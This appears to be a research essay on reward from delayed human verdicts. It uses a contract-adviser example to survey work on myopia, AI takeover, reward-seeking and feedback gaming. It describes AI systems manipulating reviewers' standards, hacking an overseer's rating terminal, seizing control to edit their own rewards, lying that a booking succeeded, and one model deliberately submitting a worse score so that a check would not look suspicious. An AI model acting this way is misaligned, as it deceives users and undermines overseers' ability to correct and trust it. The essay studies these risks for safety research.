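If the reviewers could rely on the adviser's answers, they could ask it whether anyone had altered the delivery log or whether a summary had left out an important letter. In 2021, Paul Christiano and colleagues described the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows, which they called *eliciting latent knowledge*. Solving this problem would do a great deal to protect the record.

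It would do less to protect the reviewers, because the adviser can change their standards without telling them anything false. Suppose the adviser answers every question accurately over the month, but mentions the supplier's delays next to worse delays at other firms. In the memos it drafts, it describes flexibility as the mark of a good partnership. Staff come to see late deliveries as normal, and some of them join the panel. The panel asks whether the file is accurate and complete, and the adviser truthfully says it is. The panel then approves the renewal by standards its members did not hold a month earlier.

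A more extreme case is an advertisement that makes everyone who sees it obsessed with paperclips. People who accurately predicted its effects would reject it before it ran, but after seeing it they would be delighted, even with full and accurate information about what it had done to them. A hindsight verdict therefore rewards actions that lead to futures that look good to the people living in them, including actions that achieve this by changing those people.

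Christiano's approach avoids this by separating prediction from judgment. A model learns from real outcomes to predict what an action will lead to, and people judge the predicted outcomes before the system acts. Under this approach, the adviser's developers would ask today's staff whether they want to become people who don't mind late deliveries.

Such a scheme can still end up relying on hindsight. The predicted future may contain technologies, institutions and tastes that today's evaluators don't understand, so they may rank futures by how satisfied the people in them seem. They would then be deferring to the same altered reviewers. The same problem arises if the evaluators see only predicted reports, since those reports would reflect the system's influence on the people who wrote them. One possible solution is to defer in short steps. People in 2028 judge whether 2029 is going well, and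 if it is, the people of 2029 judge 2030. Nobody then has to evaluate a world very different from their own, although a change slow enough to look harmless each year could still be approved.

The truthful-answers objection therefore holds for a forged log but not for a gradual change in standards. Reviewers could ask the adviser whether it had changed their standards, but to use the answer they would have to decide which changes they wanted. Colleagues, customers and ordinary experience would also have changed those standards during the month.

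### Rewards that stay open to revision

Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022) extends the argument to AI takeover. She imagines a company that trains a very capable model on human ratings, then sets many copies of it to work on research while continuing to train them. When the developers discover bad behaviour, they retroactively lower the reward for it, which teaches the model to avoid anything that people could later catch and punish. But if the model seized control before anyone understood what it was doing, nobody could lower its reward afterwards. Cotra argues that such a takeover would therefore earn the most reward. Human overseers can't always give the maximum, because training needs some behaviour to score higher than the rest, but a model in control of its own rewards could.

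In the discussion under the post, Cotra predicted that revising rewards would become standard practice for good behaviour as well as bad. Developers would immediately give each action a best-guess reward so that training would not have to wait, then correct it as they learned more. Even if an episode lasted only an hour, they would want to compute its final reward as late as possible, because that would make the model better at long-range planning. One commenter thought this was unlikely to be the default, since a company in a race would favour whatever it could train quickly, and would end up with a model more short-sighted than its managers. Cotra's provisional rewards address part of that objection, but developers would still have to store old actions and train on them again after the model had changed. Nobody in the thread had evidence about what companies would actually do.

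If developers did correct rewards later, training would favour models that accept a low reward now when a correction is likely to raise it. Cotra sees a benefit in this, because a model would have less reason to fool its first evaluator if others would audit the work later. But a model would also end up with a high reward if a series of poorly rewarded actions let it take control of the data centre and edit its own scores.

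Another commenter replied that this assumes the model values reward for its own sake. A model that had learned to care about not hurting people, for example, would not care what reward was recorded for last month's episode, and would not seize a data centre to change it. Cotra answered that the model need not value the recorded reward itself. Each late correction pushes the model towards behaviour that looks good by the later judgement, and it could learn to behave that way by caring about its long-run reward or about something that follows from high reward, such as having more copies of itself. The commenter accepted that late corrections would teach models to value longer-term things, but still doubted that those things would differ much from making people happy over the long term.

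The alignment researcher Alex Turner, who posts as TurnTrout, questioned why training by reward should produce a model that seeks reward. He noted that neuroscientists know that stimulating certain parts of the brain is intensely rewarding, yet they don't do this to themselves. Cotra said she was agnostic about what the model would value. She claimed that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the model's parameters, would select the strategy of working out what earns the most reward, whatever the model's motives.

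Turner's objection gives little reason to think the contract panel is safe. Training can strengthen a habit of slanting summaries even in a system that values nothing, because the slant has already occurred and raised the verdict. The objection is stronger against the takeover, which by assumption never happened in training and so was never strengthened by reward. To predict a takeover, Cotra has to assume that the model carries some goal into a new situation and plans to achieve it. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne need the same assumption for their work, in which an advanced agent intervenes in the provision of its own reward. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes their work as the limiting case.

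Carl Shulman, another researcher in the discussion, pointed out that open rewards could also give a model a reason to help other AI systems, because if those systems took over without its help, they could punish it by lowering its past rewards. He added that retroactive editing "breaks myopia as a safety property". If anyone can change a model's rewards next year, even a model that works only on one-hour tasks and cares only about its reward for each has a reason to plan beyond the hour, because its reward depends on who will be in charge of the records then.

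## What myopia means when the verdict comes late

Shulman's remark concerns an old proposal for keeping AI systems from planning too far ahead, which is to train them so that only the reward for the present action counts. This works when developers settle the reward for each action immediately. But if the contract adviser's developers base its reward on the panel's report, the reward remains undecided for thirty days, and an adviser that looks only one reward ahead may still gain by influencing the panel during that time.

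### A horizon of one step

Ordinary reinforcement learning aims at the return, so the best action may earn little now and set up a high reward later. Myopic optimization counts only the reward for the present action:

π(s_i) = argmax_a r(s_i, a)

Here s_i is the state at step i, π is the policy, and argmax_a picks the action a with the highest reward. Farquhar and colleagues note that this is the same as setting γ = 0. They prove that an agent trained this way, with an overseer's approval as part of each step's reward, has a control incentive on the current state and reward but on no later ones. An ordinary agent has a control incentive on both current and later states and rewards. The myopic agent can still gain by misleading the person who rates its current action, but not by preparing to mislead a later evaluator.

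In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2025), host Daniel Filan described reward tampering as an investment in which an agent puts in effort now to collect a high reward later. His guest David Lindner, a co-author of *MONA*, explained that under myopic optimization the later reward does not encourage the present action. Training would reinforce that action only if the overseer approved of it at the time, and an overseer who doesn't understand the scheme has no particular reason to approve.

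For the adviser, this could mean that a staff member rates each piece of work the day it is done, and the panel's verdict is not used in training.

### Short-sighted training and short-sighted thinking

The formula describes how training assigns credit, but it doesn't limit what the trained system considers when it chooses an action. Language models learn by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, yet they write coherent paragraphs, as Farquhar and colleagues point out. A coding system could learn to plan much further ahead. If a programmer rewards each new feature by how many users it will probably attract, the system may do best by working out how the company would grow over the next year, even though training scores each feature separately and immediately.

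Ngo gave a general version of this point in 2020, in an essay against myopic training. For any ordinary reward R, let Q(s, a) be the highest return still available after action a in state s. In chess, Q would indicate whether a move keeps a won position. If we then train with Q as the reward for each action and γ = 0, the best policy is the same as before, and a system that found good moves under R by planning ahead will find them the same way under Q.

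The argument also runs in the other direction. For any approval score M(s, a), define an ordinary reward

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ max_{a′} M(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next state. Adding the discounted value of the best next action, γ max_{a′} M(s′, a′), gives back M(s, a), so M is the optimal Q for this reward. Every myopic training setup therefore has a long-horizon counterpart with the same best behaviour.

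One commenter thought this proved too much, because a table of random scores also has such a counterpart, and nobody would conclude that an agent following random scores seeks power. The counterpart can be a very odd reward that no developer would write down, so its existence is little evidence of what human approval would encourage.

Ngo also added the important condition that the system must be unable to influence the training setup. If it can raise its own feedback at certain later steps, ordinary training will teach it to seek out those steps. Myopic training will teach it to raise its feedback when it reaches such a step, but should not teach it to seek those steps out.

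Rohin Shah, a safety researcher and later the senior author of *MONA*, agreed that myopic training need not produce myopic thinking. He defended the training because of the behaviour it rewards. He thought that small errors in an ordinary reward can encourage catastrophic plans, but that small errors in a person's approval of single actions are unlikely to.

### When the reward for one step is still open

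Suppose the developers set γ = 0 but let the panel decide the reward for the argument of day zero. Write h for everything that happens between submission and the panel's meeting, including what the adviser does. Training then looks for the argument a_0 that maximises

E[V(a_0, h) | a_0]

where V is the panel's verdict. Setting γ = 0 has removed the rewards for later actions from the sum, but the one reward that remains now depends on h. The proof by Farquhar and colleagues doesn't cover this case, because in their diagram the reward for a step doesn't depend on any later state. Here a path runs from the argument through the following month and back to the reward for the argument.

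Myopic credit still gives some protection. If only the argument receives the panel's verdict as its reward, the summary of day twelve gets no credit for swaying the panel. But the argument gets credit for anything it causes that affects the verdict. Suppose the argument ends by offering to keep the delivery log for the review, and the adviser has learned to write cheerful logs because staff rate them well on the day. With the invented figures used earlier, a panel approves a flawed argument 30% of the time if the file is honest and 90% of the time if the adviser has shaped it. If the offer leads to a shaped file half the time, it raises the expected reward for a flawed argument from 0.30 to 0.60. Training will therefore make the adviser more likely to make the offer, even with a discount factor of zero throughout.

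The summary also loses its protection if the panel reviews the month and grades all of the adviser's actions, the arrangement Ngo and Shah argued about.

### Ngo and Shah on judging the whole course of events

Ngo's main objection to myopic training was how much work it would take. A supervisor who has to score actions in advance must foresee every mechanism the system is supposed to learn. The developers of AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, only needed a rule that recognised a win. Ngo thought their work would have taken years or decades longer if they had needed to understand the advantages of each move before rewarding it.

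Ngo gave the example of an agent that sends an e-mail. In myopic training, the supervisor has to decide now whether the e-mail was good. In ordinary training, a supervisor who is unsure can give it a reward of 0, then reward the agent when a reply arrives that makes the answer clearer. The training process automatically assigns some of the credit for that later reward to the e-mail. He expected developers to train systems already in use the same way, rewarding them for the consequences of what they did a week or a month earlier.

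Shah answered that in myopic training, a supervisor can still see what an action led to before judging it. Developers can let a run finish, then approve or disapprove each action separately when they compute the update. Most deep reinforcement learning programs already wait until the end of a run to use their rewards, so this would hardly change them. When Shah compared the two kinds of training, he assumed that the supervisor had the same information in both.

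Ngo replied that this gives up the protection myopia was meant to provide. Suppose a series of actions manipulates the supervisor into thinking that the resulting state is wonderful. A supervisor who reviews the whole series will approve every action in it, because each helped bring that state about, and training will reinforce them all. The supervisor is then passing credit back to earlier actions, even though the training program no longer does.

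In the contract case, the adviser might offer on day zero to keep the log. On day twelve it might enter late deliveries as "rescheduled", and on day twenty-nine it might draft the panel's briefing. The panel, which now believes the renewal was a triumph, reviews the record and rates all three actions highly for contributing to it.

Shah conceded that anyone worried about manipulation spread over N actions shouldn't wait N actions before evaluating them. Ngo acknowledged that he had confused two ways of using consequences: scoring an action after seeing what it led to, and rewarding a later state so that the algorithm assigns credit to earlier actions. He edited his essay to distinguish the two and called Shah's arrangement *semi-myopia*. He granted that it removes some of the disadvantages of myopic training but is "more open to manipulation".

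Later evidence supports the point they agreed on. Farquhar and colleagues report that multi-step reward hacking can still occur under myopic optimization when approval depends on outcomes.

Semi-myopia differs somewhat from ordinary training, where the return credits every action that came before the reward, including actions nobody noticed. A panel that grades actions one at a time can notice that the adviser relabelled the late deliveries and mark that entry down, even if it likes how the contract turned out. Alex Turner argued in the same discussion that many separate judgements of approval would have to line up to produce a dangerous policy. Ngo answered that the judgements aren't separate, because the supervisor bases all of them on the same expected result. Ngo is right when the adviser has misled the panel about the contract as a whole, because that one false belief raises every mark.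 Turner's argument is stronger when a single step looks bad by itself.

### Approving an action without estimating its outcome

Ngo argued that shortening the period does not remove the danger either. He imagined a system that writes bestselling novels and submits them one paragraph at a time, so that no single paragraph can manipulate anyone. The system plans a novel full of pro-AI propaganda. The supervisor has to predict the rest of the book to judge the first paragraph, and a sufficiently detailed prediction contains the propaganda. The predicted propaganda sways the supervisor into rewarding the first paragraph before the system has written the rest.

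A vaguer prediction would be safer but less useful. A supervisor who wants a rocket has to know months ahead which nuts and bolts it will need, or they will fail to reward good early work. Ngo thought that a prediction detailed enough to cover the rocket's parts would probably also be detailed enough to include the propaganda. His example of a novel favors this argument, because the persuasive text is itself the product. The judge in the contract case can make some useful forecasts, such as whether deliveries will be late, without imagining a month of the adviser's memos and being influenced by them.

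The two never settled the underlying question of whether an overseer can approve an action without estimating how good its consequences will be. Shah thought people do this constantly. He argued that they mostly follow habits and rules of thumb, and predict consequences when something is new. Most people reject killing one person to save five others with the organs, and he doubted that they reach that judgment by comparing outcomes. He also pointed to a boat in a racing game that had learned to circle and collect points. Someone approving its actions one by one would not have approved of the circling. Shah granted that a person giving ordinary rewards would probably have stopped the boat too, but held that people are better at approving actions than at assigning rewards.

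Ngo was more concerned with systems that find new strategies, where nobody knows an action's value until they work out where it leads. If the supervisor approves whatever should lead to more berries, the system will learn to acquire power to get berries, just as it would if berries were the reward. Shah replied that the supervisor would see the attempt to take over the world and disapprove. Ngo said that a supervisor using rewards could also penalise the attempt, if equally able to notice it.

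Shah's answer depended on having an overseer more capable than the system being trained. He hoped to build one by combining people with AI assistance, for example through *debate*, in which a second AI system helps a judge by arguing against the first one's proposals. He accepted that an overseer training a more intelligent agent would probably have to focus on consequences.

Contract advice needs both kinds of judgement. A judge doesn't need to forecast the supplier's performance to reject an argument that invents a cost figure, and the same kind of rule would forbid tampering with the log. But whether to renew the contract depends on deliveries that haven't happened, so the judge must either forecast them or wait to see them before giving a verdict.

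### How long a single step lasts

Shah's concession suggests that developers should evaluate a system before it has had time to complete a manipulative plan. To do that, they have to know when a step is over. In an exchange about an older proposal of Christiano's, the computer scientist Wei Dai argued that developers may not control when a step ends.

Christiano had described an *approval-directed* agent called Arthur, which chooses whichever action its overseer, Hugh, would rate most highly. In one version, Arthur learns to predict the ratings from past examples. Dai thought this version resembled AIXI, a theoretical model of a perfect reward-maximiser, but looking only one step ahead. It might learn that seizing the terminal where Hugh enters his ratings would earn the highest rating. Christiano replied that a one-step agent would try this only if it could succeed in that step.

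Dai then asked what Arthur would count as a single step. An action might begin with a network attack that cuts Arthur off from the terminal. Arthur could then take any length of time to gain access to the terminal and enter the maximum rating. No other rating can arrive in the meantime, so in Arthur's learned model the whole operation may be one step with an excellent result.

Christiano accepted that one-step agents have problems of this kind and called them "particularly troubling" if anyone can define rewards retroactively. In the worst case, Arthur predicts that a future Arthur will escape and rewrite the rating for today's action to reward helping the escape. This prediction leads Arthur to take an action today that helps the escape, which makes the prediction come true.

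Suppose that Hugh, left alone, would rate leaving him alone at 0.8 and hacking him at 0.1, while a hacked Hugh would rate them at 0.1 and 1. In Christiano's design, Hugh also rates actions that Arthur does not take, so Arthur compares the two options as rated by whichever Hugh it expects. If it puts probability p on a hacked Hugh, leaving him alone has an expected rating of 0.8 − 0.7p and hacking him has one of 0.1 + 0.9p. Hacking has the higher expected rating once p exceeds about 0.44. Arthur therefore has a reason to hack Hugh only if it already thinks a hack is that likely, so either expectation can fulfil itself. A one-step AIXI would instead compare the ratings each action would receive once taken, 0.8 and 1, and hack Hugh.

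Christiano considered this problem subtler and less frightening than the usual one with AIXI, and thought there were many ways around it. One was to make each action too small to contain a whole plan for seizing control. The adviser's actions are already small, each a memo or a reply. Farquhar and colleagues define a step as ending with a reward, or with a response from the environment that the policy could take into account, and by that definition the adviser's month contains hundreds of steps. But the reward for the argument remains undecided through all of them. Small actions help only if the developers also finalize each rating before the next action begins.

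### Favours between one step and the next

A system that cares only about its present reward can also behave as if it cared about the future. *Open Problems with Myopia* illustrates this with a button that, when pressed, gives an agent +1 in the current episode and −10 in the next. An agent that doesn't care about the next episode should press it.

Now suppose the agent believes that its predecessor reasoned exactly as it does. If the agent presses, its predecessor probably pressed too, and the agent is about to lose 10. If it refrains, it gives up 1, but its predecessor probably refrained too, so it probably won't lose the 10. The agent therefore expects to be 9 better off if it refrains. It reaches this conclusion even though it values only its own reward and its choice can't change what the predecessor did. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is rational.

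Uncertainty about the time can have the same effect. In a variant, pressing the button takes 10 from every agent after step 1,000. If an agent doesn't know which step it is on and thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it is past step 1,000, it expects to lose more by pressing than it gains. The essay also notes that an agent could have "do not press the button" as its short-term goal, so knowing that an agent is myopic isn't enough to predict what it will do.

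Late verdicts create the same kind of exchange of favours. Shaping the file lowers the reward for today's adviser by 0.05 and adds 0.60 to the reward for a flawed argument it submitted two weeks ago. A myopic adviser gains nothing from that increase. But the reward for the argument it has just submitted depends on what it does over the next month. If it expects its later decisions to match today's, it may shape the file now, by the same reasoning that leads the agent not to press the button.

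Training that credits each action with its own reward discourages this behaviour, because an agent that refrains from pressing loses 1 every time and gets nothing in return. One reader of the essay argued on these grounds that standard methods teach reward-seeking agents not to cooperate in such dilemmas. The reader expected more cooperation if developers select among whole policies, and cited experiments that had already shown this.

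### Selection outside the training loop

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) ran those experiments on very simple learners. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in its own future inputs, as when a news recommender drives away the readers whose clicks are hard to predict. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *hidden* if the learner behaves as though the incentive weren't there, and they wanted to know which training methods keep it hidden.

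One of their tests is a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. The reward at each step is:

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more than cooperating at the present step and lowers the reward at the next step by 1. An agent that always defects gets −0.5 per step, and one that always cooperates gets 0. The agent trains with γ = 0, so it ought to defect, and it fails the test if it mostly cooperates. Cooperation is harmless in this game, but it stands for any investment in future reward that a short-sighted agent isn't supposed to make.

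The policy was a single number that set the probability of defecting. With a standard learning method alone, agents almost always passed. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which runs many learners side by side. Every T steps, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20% and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. Each learner's own training stayed fully myopic, but with large populations the agents often failed. Shorter intervals between replacements, which mean more rounds of selection, made failure more likely.

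A second test used prediction instead of moves in a game. The learner guessed two random quantities that average zero, so the best guess for each was zero. Guessing above 0.5 for one of them made the other perfectly predictable at the next step. Such a guess raised the expected squared error by at least 0.25 at the current step but allowed a lower error at the next. Learners trained in the ordinary way did not guess this way, but population-based training often led them to do so.

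Part of the explanation is that selection acts over a longer period than the learner's own training. When Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with an outer loop that maximised total reward over the last T steps, cooperation appeared only for T greater than 1, whereas population-based training produced it even at T = 1. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step and is receiving the benefit, so selection on present reward favours cooperators even though it takes no account of future reward.

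The same correlation caused failures with no outer loop. *Q-learning* estimates the value of each action from experience and usually takes the one with the higher estimate. With γ = 0 and a random move on one step in ten, it should find that defecting is better. If the agent had cooperated and defected equally often beforehand, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −0.5. But an agent that mostly repeats itself usually defects after defecting, which earns −0.5, and cooperates after cooperating, which earns 0. In three of five runs, the agent went on cooperating 80–90% of the time, even though nothing in its training rewarded an action for what happened later. For the adviser, a discount factor of zero in the code is therefore weak evidence about what training will strengthen.

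Developers also run an outer loop whenever they compare finished models and keep the best. If they train five advisers on same-day ratings and release the one whose contracts the panel most often approves, they select on behaviour over the whole month, including any habit of shaping the file. Choosing one model out of five is much weaker selection than hundreds of rounds of copying. It may not be enough to produce such a habit, but it could certainly preserve one that was already there.

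Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Showing readers an article raised their interest in its topic, and readers who disliked what they saw used the service less. Over 20 trials with 20 learners each, population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed the readership and its interests faster. The audience typically collapsed to a single type of reader within a few hundred steps. The extra change appeared only in learners more than 60% accurate. Below that, population-based training caused less change than ordinary training. The researchers built these effects on readers into the simulation, so the results show that the choice of training method can amplify them, but not how large they are among real readers.

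The proposed remedy, *context swapping*, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that a different learner receives the delayed rewards of its actions. In both simple tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary training, though small populations with very short intervals still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It did not work well in the news simulation.

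The organisation could try something similar by rotating advisers among departments, so that an adviser that had won over one panel would face another. In the experiments, however, the next learner was a competitor with its own parameters, whereas an organisation would more likely run many copies of one model. Each copy would then inherit the file that another copy had shaped, and the model as a whole would still benefit.

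## Whether trained systems act on how they are evaluated

Krueger and colleagues used very small learners and simulated news readers. To judge the risk to the contract panel, developers need evidence about language models and human reviewers. Developers control two of the five premises: whether the reward depends on a later verdict, and whether training credits the adviser's actions during the wait. Experiments can test the other three, which are whether verdicts depend on more than the quality of the work, whether an AI system can affect them in other ways, and whether training finds and strengthens behaviour that affects them this way.

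### How easily AI output sways people

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured how far a short conversation with an AI model moves people's opinions. Most of them work at the UK government's AI Security Institute or the University of Oxford. Participants rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Their partner was either an AI model instructed to persuade them or a human persuader, and they weren't told which. A control group chatted with an AI model about a non-political topic.

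Compared with the control group, the AI models raised agreement by about 14 points. Elite competitive debaters, who had spent eight paid hours on research and earned bonuses for success, raised it by about 8. The researchers then coached the debaters with the AI that had beaten them, which increased their effect to just under 10.

The AI models seem to have been more persuasive than the debaters because they wrote more. They wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers held a model to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than the coached debaters. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants who heard more false claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had made things up. Limiting the length of the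 contract adviser's memos would therefore probably weaken its influence, but the adviser could still be as persuasive as a well-prepared debater.

The effect faded with time. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversation, 2,782 participants rated their opinions again. Among them, the AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. So a panel that last heard from the adviser ten months ago should be much less influenced by it than one that heard from it yesterday.

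The study has no measurement at thirty days. If the effect shrank by the same proportion every month for ten months, almost 11 of the 12.9 points would remain after one month, but opinions may fall back quickly at first and then level off. The adviser could also talk to its reviewers again just before they met.

Hackenburg and colleagues tested AI models that had been asked to persuade people. Participants judged a policy rather than the model's own work, they had no case file to check, and their ratings were not used for training. The results show that current models can change people's opinions, but a panel with delivery records may be harder to persuade.

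### Experts with the evidence in front of them

Radiologists do have the evidence in front of them when they read a mammogram. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 of them to put 50 mammograms into the standard categories used for breast imaging. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each image. Its suggestions were correct for the first ten mammograms, which served as training, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40. Accuracy depended heavily on whether the suggestion was right:

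| Radiologists | Accuracy with a correct suggestion | Accuracy with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) cites this result in recommending that people auditing an AI judge not see its verdict first. They write that wrong suggestions roughly halved experienced radiologists' accuracy. Accuracy did roughly halve for the five very experienced readers, but it fell by about 70% in the moderately experienced group and about 75% in the inexperienced group.

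The suggestions did not come from a real AI system. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that the experiment measured how radiologists respond to what they believe is algorithmic advice. The experiment also compared correct suggestions with wrong ones, so the gap includes any help from the correct suggestions.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* avoids the second problem because its nine readers assessed brain scans both with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings with AI and 19 of 30 without it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings with or without it. Experience may protect reviewers in some tasks, though the study was small.

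For the contract panel, the more worrying error is a summary that leaves out a late delivery. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study in which the median share of cancers that readers caught fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed the cancer. Readers also spent less time on those cases. A panel might likewise skim a month of letters if the summary mentions no problems.

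Replacing the panel with an AI reviewer may not help. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a test of eight designs for AI judges of clinical notes. The judges were good at detecting added or altered facts, but they did little better than chance at telling an original note from one with a fact removed.

No AI system gained by making the errors in these medical studies, and reviewers received the advice while they were judging the case, with no delay. The studies support the premise that a reviewer's verdict can depend on what an AI system shows them, even when they could check it. They do not show whether training would make a system exploit this.

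### What models learn from users' ratings

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) tested whether training produces such behaviour. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. In each round, the researchers trained the model towards the highest-rated conversations and away from the lowest-rated ones, then collected new conversations with the updated model.

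They built four settings:

- **Therapy:** A user describes a harmful urge, such as returning to drugs, and rates a single reply. The model learned to encourage users who liked encouragement.
- **Politics:** A user asks a question that reveals their opinion. The model learned to agree strongly, even with extreme views.
- **Booking:** A user asks for a ticket, but the booking tool fails and the user can't see the error. The model learned to say that the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of the trip.
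- **Advice:** A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. They decide, experience a result, and rate the rest of the conversation in light of it. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The booking result is a good argument for having users rate the model later, because a user who had already arrived at the airport without a ticket would not reward it for lying about the booking.

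The advice setting comes closest to the contract panel. The model's first reply changes what happens to the user, and that experience changes the user's later ratings. Training added up the ratings over the conversation, so the first reply also received credit for the later ratings. But the conversation had only two steps, and the simulated users enjoyed the harmful choice, which Williams and colleagues admit is unrealistic. The setting shows that training can reward a model for steering its reviewer's experience over one step.

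The most important result comes from a version of the therapy setting in which only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. Their background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, while other users seemed independent. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% and give the other users appropriate advice. It still learned to do this when the descriptions did not call anyone gullible.

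Williams and colleagues note that paid raters are harder to target, because a model usually has no information about the particular person who will rate it. The contract adviser, however, would have spent a month answering its raters' questions, and could have learned which panel members read the appendices and which rely on the summary.

The researchers tried two remedies. First, they mixed standard safety examples into the training data. Even when these examples made up 75% of the data, they barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, though they improved the model's scores on public safety tests. Second, the researchers used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying about successful bookings and learned to steer users away from booking instead, which is harder to detect. Similarly,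 in the contract case, training could still reinforce slanted summaries even if an auditor caught every false log entry.

The model's written reasoning was also an unreliable warning. When the researchers let the model reason before replying, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. This fits the earlier point that training can strengthen influence without the system planning to raise its score, although written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

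Fixed criteria make it harder for a model to win over its evaluator, but the model can still learn to exploit gaps in them. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe a medical model whose reward was the sum of points from a list of criteria. The model could delay the decisive instruction, such as calling emergency services, and make up the lost points with extra advice. When judged by criteria that physicians had written and that were kept out of training, its answers became less appropriate than the untrained model's.

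Williams and colleagues also tried training over conversations of up to ten steps. Training became unstable, and they did not see significantly more harmful behaviour than with one or two steps. They attribute this to their training method, so better methods could give a different result. But their experiments provide no evidence for long plans, such as getting a friendly manager onto the panel and drafting the brief that the manager will read.

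They call this behavior *feedback gaming* because the model mostly exploited the way users already gave ratings. They reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes to users. The results are therefore good evidence, at least with simulated people, that training can lead a model to find a gullible reviewer. They did not test whether it can also lead a model to slowly change a reviewer's standards over a month.

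### Acting on beliefs about the grader

Cotra's takeover argument depends on a model that works out what will earn a high reward and applies this knowledge in new situations. A model can learn to flatter users, by contrast, without knowing that anyone is scoring it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested part of Cotra's idea in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. The researchers come from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems. They call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes is rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its output.

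Simply telling a model what the grader wants is a poor test, because the model may recognise the test and behave as it thinks the testers would like. The researchers therefore changed the model's beliefs through further training. They generated thousands of artificial articles, memos and transcripts describing what different people or processes prefer, without showing any AI system acting on those preferences. One copy of the model trained on documents in which the grader likes feature f and the developer likes the opposite. Another copy trained on documents with these preferences swapped. The measure is the difference in how often the two copies produce f:

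R(grader likes f, developer dislikes f) − R(grader dislikes f, developer likes f)

R is the share of outputs with feature f. A positive difference means that the model follows the grader's preference over the developer's. It matters that the two preferences conflict, because a model told only the grader's preference might assume that the developer shared it.

The researchers first tried the method on models they had trained to please a particular party. It usually identified that party, but a model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four tests.

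They then applied it to four snapshots from a capability-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain editing tool, but it needs the tool to finish the job. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other's said the reverse.

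| Snapshot | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The belief that the grader rewards honesty changed the late model's behaviour. The documents did not teach it to break promises, since 87% is close to its rate before it read them. A similar gap appeared in a task that tempted the model to falsify reports.

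Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, later snapshots more often sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. When the documents set two of these three against each other, the results changed much less during training, so the models had not simply become more responsive to the documents.

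Training that rewards cheating increased the effect. On one style choice, gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, shifted towards the grader by an average of 33 percentage points. The shift was 86 points in a version that Redwood Research, another safety group, had trained on coding tasks where the model learned to edit the tests. In the same comparison for Kimi K2.5, the shift was 2 points for the original model and 15 for the trained version.

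This is evidence against the most reassuring reading of Turner's doubts, that training only strengthens habits and never makes a model responsive to reward itself. But the increase over time comes from a single training run, and most tasks were short. The method also involves extra training that changes the model being measured, and the researchers have not ruled out side effects. Models that correctly answered questions about the documents often failed to recall them while working.

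They also leave open why the models side with the grader. A model may value approval for its own sake, or it may seek approval now to protect a later goal, for example by avoiding retraining. Either motive would produce the results above. Researchers could distinguish the two by changing a model's beliefs about whether its grader has any power over its later goals. Other open questions include whether reward-seeking models are harder to align and whether more capable models will notice that their new beliefs are artificial.

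The grader in these experiments also differs greatly from the panel. It is an automated process with fixed preferences, so the model can satisfy it but doesn't have a month to change it, as the adviser does with the panel. The method could get closer to the contract case if one copy of the adviser learned that a panel will read its delivery log in thirty days and another learned that nobody will ever read it. If the two copies wrote their logs differently, that would show that a belief about a distant review affects present work.

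Outside such tests, there are scattered signs that models consider that they might be checked later. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's documentation of Claude Mythos in which the model obtained the correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents involved in an incident that July seemed mainly to be trying to understand how their evaluation's scorer worked.

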